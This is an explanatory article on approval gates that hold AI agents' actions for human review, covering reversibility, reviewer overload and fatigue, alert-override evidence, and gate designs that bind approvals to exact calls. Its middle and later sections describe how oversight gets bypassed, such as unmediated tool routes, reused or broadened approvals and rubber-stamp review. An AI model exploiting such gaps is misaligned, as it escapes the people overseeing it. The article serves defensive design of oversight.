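# Gates between fast AI agents and human decisions

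## What a gate is and why agents need one

An AI agent pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. It can run commands, edit files, send email and change records far faster than a person can check its work. A gate is a checkpoint outside the agent, between it and the things it can affect. The gate holds a proposed action until a rule, another AI model or a person, called the reviewer, decides whether it may go ahead.

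Gates go by several names. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software built around language models, calls them approval gates. Others call them human-in-the-loop checkpoints. The term "commit boundary" comes from databases, where committing a change makes it permanent, and *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) uses "commit-boundary mechanisms" for a group of recent systems that check actions close to the point of execution. All these names rest on the distinction between a proposal and its effect, which Salas (2026) draws in *Authority at Commit Time*. An agent can draft a payment or a deletion from out-of-date information without doing harm, as long as something else controls the step that carries out the draft.

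### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software puts the user's request in a prompt, which is the text a language model receives as input. The model then either writes a final message to the user or requests a tool call, which is a single action for the software to perform, such as listing the files in a folder. The software performs the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes its final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final message.

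The model only produces text. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the actions the model requests, and a gate belongs between the request and the action. A prompt instruction to ask before deleting anything is not a gate in this sense, because nothing holds the deletion if the model fails to follow the instruction.

Most harnesses also limit the loop as a whole. Zhou and colleagues list maximum step counts, cost ceilings and timeouts. These limits stop an agent from running forever, but they don't check individual actions, so an agent can still do damage with a single action.

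An agent's closing message is a poor place to look for problems because the agent has already done its work by the time the message arrives. As Bolin points out, a coding agent's main output is often the code it has written or changed on the user's machine.

### Ten actions by one coding agent

Suppose some customers of an online shop have two copies of their delivery address on file, and a developer asks a coding agent to find the fault, fix it and clean up the records. The agent might take the following ten actions. The last one changes the production database, which is the live database that the shop's orders depend on.

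| | What the agent does | Can anyone undo it? | Where a person could step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the source file that saves addresses | Nothing to undo | Reading the log later, if at all |
| 2 | Searches the rest of the code for related functions | Nothing to undo | Reading the log later, if at all |
| 3 | Runs the existing tests on the developer's machine | Usually nothing to undo | Watching, and stopping a run that goes wrong |
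| 4 | Edits the source file | Yes, if version control holds the earlier text | Reading the edit afterwards |
| 5 | Downloads and installs a software library | Partly: the library's code may already have run | Approving the download first |
| 6 | Uploads the fix to the team's shared repository | Mostly: colleagues may have copied it | Reviewing the fix before it joins the main code |
| 7 | Puts the fix live on the shop's website | Partly: the old version can return, but orders taken meanwhile stand | Approving the release first |
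| 8 | Reads customer records from the production database | No record changes, but the data has left the database | Approving the query first |
| 9 | Emails the affected customers | No | Approving the text and the recipients first |
| 10 | Deletes the duplicate rows from the production database | Only with a saved copy, and not always then | Approving the exact deletion first |

Action 8 can disclose data even though, like action 1, it only reads. The result of every tool call goes back into the prompt, and the prompt goes to the model, which often runs on another company's computers. Salas therefore counts a nominally read-only call as an effect when it carries protected data across a boundary and nobody can undo the disclosure.

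The person could also step in before action 1, by setting a narrower goal or asking for a plan, or after action 10, by investigating what went wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the person has different information at each of these points. Someone who approves the plan "remove duplicate addresses" can't tell that the deletion command in action 10 matches on surname alone, because that is visible only in the command itself.

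### Reversible and irreversible actions

The third column of the table needs a firmer definition. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agent actions by what they do to the world outside the agent. Some change nothing. An action *a* is reversible if there is a second action *a*⁻¹ such that carrying out *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world exactly as it was:

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

Here "id" means no change. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a later action can bring the world to an acceptable state, as a refund does for a mistaken charge. An action is irreversible if compensation is impossible or would cost too much.

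Someone has to check whether the equation holds in a given office at a given time. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is acting must already have the power to write that state back without another person's help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

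The edit in action 4 will normally pass on all three counts, but the deletion in action 10 can fail on any of them. There may be no saved copy of the rows, only a database administrator may be able to restore them, or a courier may already have set out with a parcel for the wrong address. Even with a good backup, restoring last night's copy of the whole database would wipe out today's orders. Waghmare and Sufi similarly warn that putting back the old version of a file can erase a colleague's later work.

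Researchers disagree about whether a sent message can be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate ordinary screens and buttons, holds that a follow-up cancellation can counterbalance a mistaken notification. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because deleting it does not make the reader forget. On the first view, the agent in action 9 could send its email and correct it later, while on the second, a person should see the email before it goes. Although a correction can repair a false statement, it cannot undo a leak, so the second view is the safer default when the content is confidential.

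Reversibility also differs from severity, which is how much harm an action could do if it were wrong. Wrong prices on the shop's website are easy to correct, but an hour of them may still be expensive. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes do not replace a judgement of severity or a check on whether the agent had permission.

### In, on and over the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. It traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several older fields. In aviation the human was there to prevent accidents, in autonomous weapons to authorise consequential acts, and in machine learning to supply training feedback. The user of an agent now has all of these jobs at once, usually while trying to get other work done.

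Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, set out three arrangements:

- **In the loop**, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. Control is at its strongest and work at its slowest. The arrangement fails when the reviewer approves everything out of habit.
- **On the loop**, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and intervenes in exceptional cases. It fails when attention drifts or when too many alerts arrive.
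- **Over the loop**, a person sets goals and limits and reviews overall results. It copes with large volumes, but harm to any one customer may come to light late.

Terms vary at the far end of the range. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) uses "human-in-command" for something close to over the loop, including the power to decide when to use the system at all. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) uses "out of the loop" for its third category, in which the agent acts alone with occasional guidance. This gives the human less control than "human-in-command" does.

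In-the-loop approval would mean ten requests for the agent at the online shop, which is tolerable, but several hundred tool calls would be too many. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that approving every action of an agent on a long task is inherently impossible. The limit is the reviewer's review capacity, the number of decisions a person can make well in a given time. They propose combining the arrangements according to the stakes. The developer could set a standing rule that no agent touches customer data without permission (over the loop), monitor the tests and edits (on the loop), and approve actions 7 to 10 one at a time (in the loop).

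There is a dispute over whether approving every action counts as oversight. Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), define a human on the loop as someone who can prevent, change or override a decision that the process would reach without them. With a human in the loop, the process reaches no decision without that person's contribution. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes from this that a person who must approve every output is merely a gate in the process, and that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight. That definition is debatable, since a reviewer who reads each request and sometimes refuses is surely overseeing something. But the argument shows that a click on "approve" is not enough to establish that a person exercised judgement.

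### Before, after, or on a trigger

The arrangements define the person's role, but a designer must also settle when the person decides. Zhou and colleagues find three common patterns. Approval before execution pauses the agent before every action that might matter. Review after execution lets the agent act and then shows the result to a person. Escalation on a trigger lets the agent run until a signal of risk appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and only then sends the proposed action to a person. The escalation rate is the share of actions sent to a person.

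Robots need more kinds of human control. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) keeps approval, escalation and later review as separate modes. It adds two more for a machine already in motion, which let a person interrupt it at any time or take over the controls.

Review after the fact works for the file edit in action 4, because the developer can read the change and discard it. It doesn't work for the email in action 9, which can't be recalled once sent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible.

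### Misses, false alarms and approval fatigue

The rule, model or human reviewer that decides at a gate can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that get through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the gate stops or escalates.

In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A rule escalates 8 of the dangerous actions and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so its miss rate is 20 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. The reviewer receives 107 requests, of which only 8, about one in thirteen, should be refused. Most of the requests are harmless even though the rule is right about 90 per cent of harmless actions, because harmless actions are so much more common than dangerous ones.

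A rule can easily bring its miss rate to zero by escalating everything, or its false alarm rate to zero by escalating nothing.

The reviewer in the example will approve a dozen requests for every one that should be refused. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more of these requests. Every false alarm from the rule uses up some of the attention the reviewer needs for the real ones, so lowering the rule's miss rate by escalating more often may raise the reviewer's miss rate.

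### Three questions to ask of any gate

A gate needs to stop the action, pick the right actions to stop, and lead to a good decision. It can do two of these well and still be useless.

Stopping an action takes more than a dialogue box. Salas requires what security engineers call complete mediation, which means that every route by which the agent can affect the world must end at a point the gate controls. Bolin notes that the sandbox that confines commands in Codex applies only to the command-line tool that comes with Codex, while tools from other suppliers must enforce their own safeguards. A company that checks only the commands therefore has no gate on what the agent does through those other tools.

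*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* argues that the human checkpoint belongs on irreversible steps rather than routine ones. Suppose a gate asks about every file the agent reads in actions 1 and 2, then lets the deletion in action 10 run because the developer once ticked "always allow database commands". That gate interrupts at the wrong steps, even if it reliably holds every action it is set to hold.

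A good decision also depends on what the reviewer can see and do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says the reviewer should be able to inspect the evidence, reject or modify the plan, pause the run, withdraw the agent's access and restore a safe state. A reviewer with ten seconds, a one-line summary and no practical way to reject the deletion will approve it whether or not it is right.

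Weaknesses on the three questions compound. Let *c* be the share of dangerous actions that reach the gate, *s* the share of those that the gate escalates to a reviewer, and *d* the share of escalated dangerous actions that the reviewer refuses. If the gate lets through whatever it does not escalate, it stops a share *c* × *s* × *d* of all dangerous actions. With values of 90, 80 and 75 per cent, none of which looks alarming alone, the gate stops 54 per cent.

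## How many decisions a reviewer can make well

The share of dangerous requests that a reviewer refuses, the *d* in *c* × *s* × *d*, depends on how many requests arrive. A reviewer who refuses 75 per cent of dangerous requests on a day with ten requests will probably refuse a smaller share on a day with three hundred. When many agents run behind a gate, its usefulness depends largely on how far *d* falls and at what volume it starts to fall. Several papers from 2026 model this decline, but much of the evidence on real people comes from older kinds of high-volume review.

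### Requests per hour against reviews per hour

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) compares two rates. *G* is the number of decisions needing approval that a system generates in a given time, and *H* is the number that a person can meaningfully verify in that time. The paper counts a decision as verified only if the reviewer understands the change, what it implies and how it could go wrong. Glancing at passing results from automated tests does not count.

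While *G* stays at or below *H*, the reviewer can look into every request. As *G* rises above *H*, the reviewer has less time for each one. When *G* is far above *H*, approval becomes what Romanchuk and Bondar call ritual review, in which the reviewer signs whether or not they understand the request. The reviewer falls back on whatever is quickest to check, such as a test result or the agent's own report that it has finished. The log records the same approval whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on it or one second.

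Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each making 20 tool calls an hour, and its gate escalates 10 per cent of the calls. If each request takes two minutes to review:

50 × 20 × 0.10 = 100 requests an hour

100 × 2 minutes = 200 minutes of review in every hour

The company needs 3.3 reviewers working without a break. If each reviewer spends 45 minutes of the hour reviewing, it needs 4.4, or five in practice. If it has only one, *G* is 100 and *H* is 30, and that reviewer would have to handle each request in 36 seconds to keep up.

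A company might respond by adding more automated tests before the approval step. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this makes matters worse, because each test gives the reviewer another passing result to rely on but no more time to read the code. Their conclusion depends largely on how they define *H*, which counts only decisions that the reviewer understands. A test that catches faults by itself does not raise *H*, even though fewer faulty changes get through. Extra tests can therefore make the whole system safer even if they weaken the human check.

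They also claim that review fails abruptly. Past some threshold τ, where *G* exceeds τ*H*, verification stops working as a basis for decisions altogether. They derive this from five conditions:

- *G* can exceed any fixed *H*.
- Every approval requires a recorded human action.
- Nobody takes ownership of decisions in batches.
- The organisation favours speed over depth.
- Authority attaches to each individual decision.

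None of these conditions implies a sudden break. A reviewer short of time could read half the requests properly and approve the rest without reading them, and that would still catch some problems. Romanchuk and Bondar offer no measurements and say that their argument doesn't need any. That is fair for the claim that capacity is limited, but whether quality drops suddenly or declines gradually depends on how people behave, which we can't learn from definitions.

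The argument covers only decisions that are irreversible or where a mistake would do serious damage, such as deployments and payments. The larger concern is who can be responsible for an approval that nobody understood.

### Errors that nobody counts

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes a similar argument but separates the number of items from the work each one takes. *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* is the reviewer time that each needs at the required depth, and *C* is the reviewer time available. Proper review is possible only if

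*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

In the example, requests need *V* × *L* = 200 minutes of review an hour, and a single reviewer supplies 60. Romanchuk and Bondar write *V* as *G* and *C*/*L* as *H*. Writing *L* separately is useful because requests differ so much. A one-line deletion command and a two-thousand-line code change each count as one request.

Naito divides *L* into three kinds of work. The reviewer works out what sort of statement an output contains, and so which standard applies. They then judge the output and act on that judgement, for example by writing a reasoned rejection. More accurate AI models mostly reduce the judging. The other two tasks remain, and the work of acting on judgements grows if better models produce more output that somebody has to act on.

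The ratio *C*/(*VL*) is the fraction of the required review time that is available. For the lone reviewer it is 60/200, or 0.3. When the ratio is below one, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets a shallower review, and Naito infers that the share of errors detected, *d*, falls in both cases.

The number of missed errors follows in two steps. If a share *p* of the outputs contains an error, *V* outputs contain *Vp* errors. Reviewers detect a share *d* of these, so they catch *Vpd* and miss the remainder:

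*Vp* − *Vpd* = *Vp*(1 − *d*)

For example, suppose the reviewer reads 30 requests an hour at full depth and approves any others unread. (This assumption is not Naito's.) One request in a hundred contains an error, and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors in what they read. If 30 requests arrive each hour, there are 30 errors in 100 hours, of which the reviewer catches 24 and misses 6. If 100 arrive each hour, there are 100 errors in the same period, and the reviewer still catches 24 but misses 76.

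The volume has slightly more than tripled and missed errors have risen almost thirteenfold, but the number of errors caught is the same. A manager who judges the gate by the bad actions it has caught would see no change. Naito points out that institutions see and respond to the errors caught, *Vpd*, while the harm comes from the errors missed, *Vp*(1 − *d*).

The formula also shows why better AI may not relieve the reviewer. In an example from Naito, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half, since 3 × ½ = 1.5. Human inspectors also tend to miss rare targets, so *d* may fall as errors become less common.

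Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the load keeps growing. If load grows 30 per cent a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity delays overload by 2.6 years, so Naito argues for capping the inflow instead. That part of the argument applies poorly to a company's own agents, because the company can switch some of them off. Naito wrote about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit and the institution can't control the volume.

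The inequality itself applies to both, but Naito calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis. Nobody has measured how fast *d* falls as the ratio drops.

### Delay near full capacity

A reviewer who can clear 30 requests an hour can still fall behind when sent 29, because the requests don't arrive evenly. If five arrive together, the fifth waits eight minutes before the reviewer opens it, even if the rest of the hour is quiet.

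The standard way to estimate such delays is a single-server queue. If requests arrive at an average rate λ and the reviewer can clear them at rate μ, the average time from request to decision is

*W* = 1/(μ − λ)

Little's law, a general result about queues, then gives the average number of requests waiting or under review as λ × *W*. For a reviewer who clears 30 an hour:

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
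|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 29 |

An increase from 24 to 29 requests an hour adds about a fifth to the work and makes the average delay six times as long. At 30 or more requests an hour, the backlog keeps growing, so there is no stable average delay.

These figures assume that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. They also assume that review times follow an exponential distribution averaging two minutes, with many short reviews and a few long ones. One reviewer takes requests in order without breaks, no request drops out, and the averages are over a long run. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average time to a decision would be 6 minutes at 24 requests an hour and 31 minutes at 29. Delays would be longer if requests came in bursts, which is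 likely when several agents start similar jobs together.

Gates that hold actions break the assumption of steady arrivals, because an agent waiting for an answer often can't make further requests. In the earlier example of 50 agents and one reviewer, a running agent sends a request every 30 minutes on average. The reviewer clears 30 requests an hour, so each agent gets a decision about once every 100 minutes. The agent works for 30 of those minutes and waits for the other 70. At any moment about 35 agents are idle, and the company gets the work of 15.

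This costs money, but it doesn't make the decisions worse as long as the reviewer keeps spending two minutes on each. The queue formula assumes this, but a real reviewer can see 35 requests waiting and knows that spending 36 seconds on each would keep all the agents running. If the company measures only how long its agents wait, it encourages the reviewer to hurry.

### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

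So far the reviewer's only problem has been lack of time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who also gets worse with each request. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan labelled 42 of them as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules and a language model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and every action at or above a chosen threshold goes to the simulated reviewer. Lowering the threshold raises the escalation rate.

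The reviewer's reliability after ℓ escalations is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* here is a number of reviews, whereas Naito's *C* is an amount of time. With *C* set to 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review. Reliability falls to 60 per cent at the 45th review and 20 per cent at the 65th, then stays at 20 per cent.

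A dangerous action can get through if it scores below the threshold for review, or if a reviewer sees it and approves it. A reviewer who sees a dangerous action approves it with probability 1 − *r*(ℓ). Turan counts the actions that need approval and those that should be blocked as dangerous, 83 in total, and looks for the threshold that lets the fewest through.

| Reviews before fatigue begins (*C*) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at the best rate | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
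|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, asking the reviewer about every action is worse than asking about roughly two thirds of them. As the escalation rate increases, safety first rises and then falls.

No people took part in this simulation. Turan says the inverted U follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If the reviewer never tired, *r*(ℓ) would always be 1, and escalating everything would let no dangerous actions through. You can approximate the last column by hand from the formula alone. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the 125, about 61, 51 and 35 per cent of them would get through.

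The result also depends on harmless requests being escalated, because these false alarms cause the damage. If every escalated action were dangerous, escalating one more could only help, since even the exhausted reviewer stops a fifth of what they see.

The test set may understate the problem because two thirds of its actions are dangerous, a far higher share than in an agent's ordinary work. But the simulation may also overstate it, because the simulated reviewer never rests. If the same 125 requests were spread over five days at 25 a day, with full recovery each night, a reviewer whose *C* is 25 would never tire. Turan also notes that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so they would let through a higher share of dangerous actions in practice.

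In a related simulation, Turan finds that deliberately overloading the reviewer makes a dangerous approval more likely.

Treating 64 per cent as a target would be a mistake. The simulation shows that more escalation can make a system less safe if reviewers tire quickly enough and do not recover. Finding out whether real reviewers tire this way requires experiments that follow people through a session of reviewing an agent's work. Turan proposes a study to fit the curve to real reviewers.

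### Patent examiners with less time

The best measurements of time pressure come from the US Patent Office, which allots examiners a set number of hours per application and cuts that time by roughly 10 to 15 per cent with each promotion. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) uses those promotions to study how the same person does the same task with less time. The main analysis covers about 1.16 million applications and 9,000 examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners don't just receive easier cases.

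Between grade 7 and grade 14 on the government pay scale, a patent examiner's time allowance per application falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4 in artificial intelligence, and from 19.7 hours to 10.2 in compound tools, one of the simplest fields. Frakes and Wasserman found that an examiner's grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points between those grades, depending on how they accounted for experience. The overall grant rate was 68 per cent.

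A higher grant rate need not mean worse decisions, so Frakes and Wasserman looked for signs of quality. After promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions themselves. They also became less likely to reject an application as obvious, a kind of rejection that takes especially long to prepare. The patents they granted were less likely to succeed at the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application.

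Promoted examiners have less time, but they also tend to have higher pay, more experience and sometimes looser supervision. Pay rises within a grade did not bring higher grant rates, and examiners who stayed in one grade long enough began to grant less as they gained experience. Supervision loosens only at the top promotions, but grant rates also rose at the lower ones. Having less time remains the most convincing explanation, though the attempt to separate promotion from experience relies heavily on examiners who were promoted slowly.

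In the simplest version of the analysis, the grant rate was higher than at grade 7 by 3.8 percentage points at grade 9, 7.7 at grade 11, 11.5 at grade 12 and 18.6 at grade 14. This increase was gradual, with no sign of the sudden failure that Romanchuk and Bondar predict. They could reply that an examiner with ten hours per application is far from the threshold.

Patent examination is most like agent review when time runs out. An examiner has to grant the patent unless they can state grounds for rejecting it, and a grant needs almost no justification. Many approval prompts have the same bias, since approving takes one click and refusing means working out what the agent should do instead. Examiners and reviewers who are short of time therefore tend to err by approving.

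Examiners, however, spend hours on a case, while an agent's reviewer may spend seconds. The study also varied the time allowed per case rather than the number of decisions in a sitting, so it supports the claim that cutting review time makes approval more lenient but has little bearing on Turan's fatigue curve.

### Doctors and medication alerts

Prescribing software interrupts doctors at a pace much closer to that of an agent's approval prompts. It warns of an allergy or a dangerous drug combination, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the alert. Overriding an alert is like approving an action that a gate has flagged.

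Prescribers override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent. In the data behind *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. They overrode 98.5 per cent of alerts about life-threatening reactions, so the seriousness of the recorded reaction made almost no difference.

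Overriding an alert is often the right decision, though. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 per cent. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* (2022), researchers checked 382 alerts against medical records and judged only 28 clinically relevant, but they had deliberately picked drugs whose alerts doctors often override.

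Doctors did worse with alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) rated only 29.4 per cent of 289 sampled overrides as appropriate. An approval rate alone therefore doesn't show a reviewer's miss rate, so someone has to go back and check what the reviewer approved.

It is harder to establish whether large numbers of alerts cause the overrides. In the kidney study, prescribers who triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5 per cent of them, while the others averaged 70 per cent. That looks like fatigue, but overrides could also increase the number of alerts, because a doctor who overrides an alert leaves the drug in place and may see the same alert at the next prescription.

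Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to find out whether doctors develop alert fatigue because they are overloaded with information or because they get used to repeated alerts. The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and mid-2013.

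For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder, a relative fall that would take an acceptance rate of 20 per cent to 14. They were also 10 per cent less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year made no detectable difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline in the months after their launch.

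This fits poorly with a simple counter like Turan's, in which every request wears the reviewer down by the same amount. Crowding and repetition seem to have mattered more than the running total. But Ancker and colleagues measured workload over a year, so they could have missed a decline within a single afternoon. Their data are also observational, and clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which goes against the general pattern. The drug alerts themselves are of little use for measuring fatigue, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of them from the start.

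Some alerts fare better. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) reports that clinicians accepted 40 per cent of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts from a system that had screened out many unimportant warnings. The force of the alert may also matter. In a hospital system described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2 per cent and reminders about 1 per cent. The system used different alert levels for different kinds of problem, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the level.

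Reviewing an agent's work closely resembles responding to alerts about medical orders in some ways. Both involve frequent interruptions, many false alarms and a quick way past each one. The main difference is that a doctor is defending an order they have just written for a patient they know, while a person reviewing an agent is judging somebody else's proposal, often with less context. The reviewer may be more willing to refuse the proposal, but may also find it harder to tell when they should.

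### Insurance claims signed in batches

The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 on a system at the US health insurer Cigna that involved very little human review. Software checked whether the test or procedure in each claim was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

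According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 in that time and another more than 80,000. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

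The set-up looks much like a reviewer approving an agent's actions in bulk, because software proposes a decision and a person with formal authority signs it. Here the person signed a denial, but was still accepting the software's output. Patients could appeal, at least in principle, although Cigna expected only about 5 per cent to do so. A deletion that an agent carries out without a backup, however, can't be reversed.

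The case is weak evidence about fatigue because, according to the former employees, Cigna designed the process so that the doctors never had to open a file. ProPublica had no error rate for the denials, though it described one denied $350 blood test that an independent reviewer later found medically necessary.

The case does suggest a test that a company can run on its own approval logs. At two minutes per claim, the doctor who denied 121,000 claims in two months would have needed about 4,000 hours, nearly three times the total hours in that period. If reviewing the agent actions one person approved would have taken more hours than that person worked, most of those actions went through without a real review.

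## How a gate holds an action until it is decided

A careful reviewer helps only if the action waits for their decision and the action that runs is the one they approved. Both conditions depend on how the gate's software works.

### One deletion, step by step

Suppose the online shop's agent has reached action 10 and requests a tool call that would delete 40 duplicate address rows from the production database. The database hasn't changed yet.

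The gate first saves exactly what the agent requested. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software that agents operate, it saves the tool's name, its parameters, the records they refer to and a risk assessment. The gate suspends the agent, sends the request to a reviewer and gives the agent an estimated waiting time. If the reviewer approves, the software resumes from the saved request, so the parameters can't change during the wait. If the reviewer refuses, the agent receives the reason and can pass it on to the user.

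With the safeguards that the rest of this section explains, the whole sequence looks like this:

```
when the agent requests a tool call:
    call = exact copy of the tool, its parameters, the agent and the session
    rule = check the rules for this call          # allow, refuse or ask

    if rule is "ask":
        save the call, the relevant state of the world and an expiry time
        suspend the agent and send the request to a reviewer
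        answer = wait for a decision until the expiry time
        if there is no answer:              answer = "refuse"
        if the relevant state has changed:  answer = "refuse"
        if answer is "approve":             mark the approval as used
    else:
        answer = rule

    if answer is "refuse":
        log the call and the reason
        return the reason to the agent
    else:
        result = run the copied call with the gate's own credentials
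        log the call, the decision and the result
        return the result to the agent
```

The gate marks the approval as used before it runs the call. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, follows the same order, and the approval stays used even if the tool fails. Retrying a failed deletion therefore requires a new approval. This is inconvenient, but the tool may have deleted some of the rows before it reported the failure.

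Some agents write a short program that calls several tools, instead of requesting one call at a time. The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) scans such a program for sensitive tools and pauses before running it, so one pause can cover many calls. But if the program computes its parameters as it runs, the reviewer may see, for example, that it will delete rows but not which ones.

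The log should cover more than the final answer. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, the log records the agent's proposal, the decision under each rule, anything a person did and the outcome. If the log also shows when the reviewer opened each request, the company can run the check on review time that the Cigna case suggested.

### Tying an approval to one exact call

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out that under European payment law, the code a customer enters to authorise a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee. The customer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. An approval for an agent's action can likewise be linked to the details the reviewer saw and become invalid if they change. If the approval covered "the database task" in general, the agent could delete 4,000 rows after the reviewer had agreed to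 40.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, a separate program that stands between the agent and its tools. It puts each call into a standard form, so two ways of writing the same file path or email address come out identical. It then computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes. When the reviewer approves, their phone signs that digest. If the agent resubmits the call with different parameters, the digests don't match and nothing runs. Otherwise the gateway runs its own stored copy of the call. Each approval expires after a set time and works only once.

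A reviewer can also approve a range of similar calls. The gateway then limits how many times the approval can be used and requires every parameter to match the original call, except those the reviewer has explicitly allowed to vary within a limit. For example, a standing approval for refunds might fix the account the money comes from, allow any customer, cap each refund at €20 and end after ten refunds.

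In 27,108 scripted trials, the gateway stopped every attempt to change an approved call or reuse an old approval, while approvals that covered a whole session stopped none. The developers ran this test on their own design, without human participants.

Many tools for building agents offer weaker guarantees. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them and could measure whether only the approved action would run in eight approval mechanisms. Three ran only what the reviewer had approved, one did so with an exception, and four could run something different, though in one of those the gap was minor. In five mechanisms, a single approval could let an action run twice if the software returned to an earlier saved state. The researchers tested the mechanisms as their makers document them, and a careful developer can close several of these gaps. They did not test the widely used coding agents Claude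 Code, Codex or Cursor.

### When nobody answers

In sample code for its agent governance toolkit, Microsoft requires two approvals and sets a time limit of 30 minutes. A designer who sets a time limit must decide what happens when it passes. The safe default is to refuse the action, because approving it would treat a reviewer's absence as consent.

When reviewers are overloaded, refusal by default rejects many requests that no one has read. The company in the earlier example has 50 agents and one reviewer, who clears 30 requests an hour. Each agent works for about 30 minutes between requests and, with no time limit, waits about 70 minutes for a decision. With a 30-minute limit, and assuming that an agent turns to other work after a refusal, each cycle of work and waiting takes about an hour, so the 50 agents send about 50 requests an hour. The reviewer answers 30 of them, and the other 20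 expire unread.

If the gate refuses expired requests, the company loses those 20 actions, some of which it needed. If the gate approves them, 40 per cent of the actions it singled out for human review run without any review.

*Agent-First Tool API* lets the agent work on other tasks during the wait and notifies it when the decision arrives, so one risky operation can't hold up a whole session. But if the 50 agents kept working, they would send 100 requests an hour again, and about 70 of those would expire.

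The gate can also crash. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, a crash halts all actions, though the paper notes that halting can itself cause failures when timing is critical. Deleting old database rows can wait until somebody restarts the gate, but a robot that stops halfway through handing someone a heavy object may be more dangerous than one that finishes the movement.

### When the world changes during the wait

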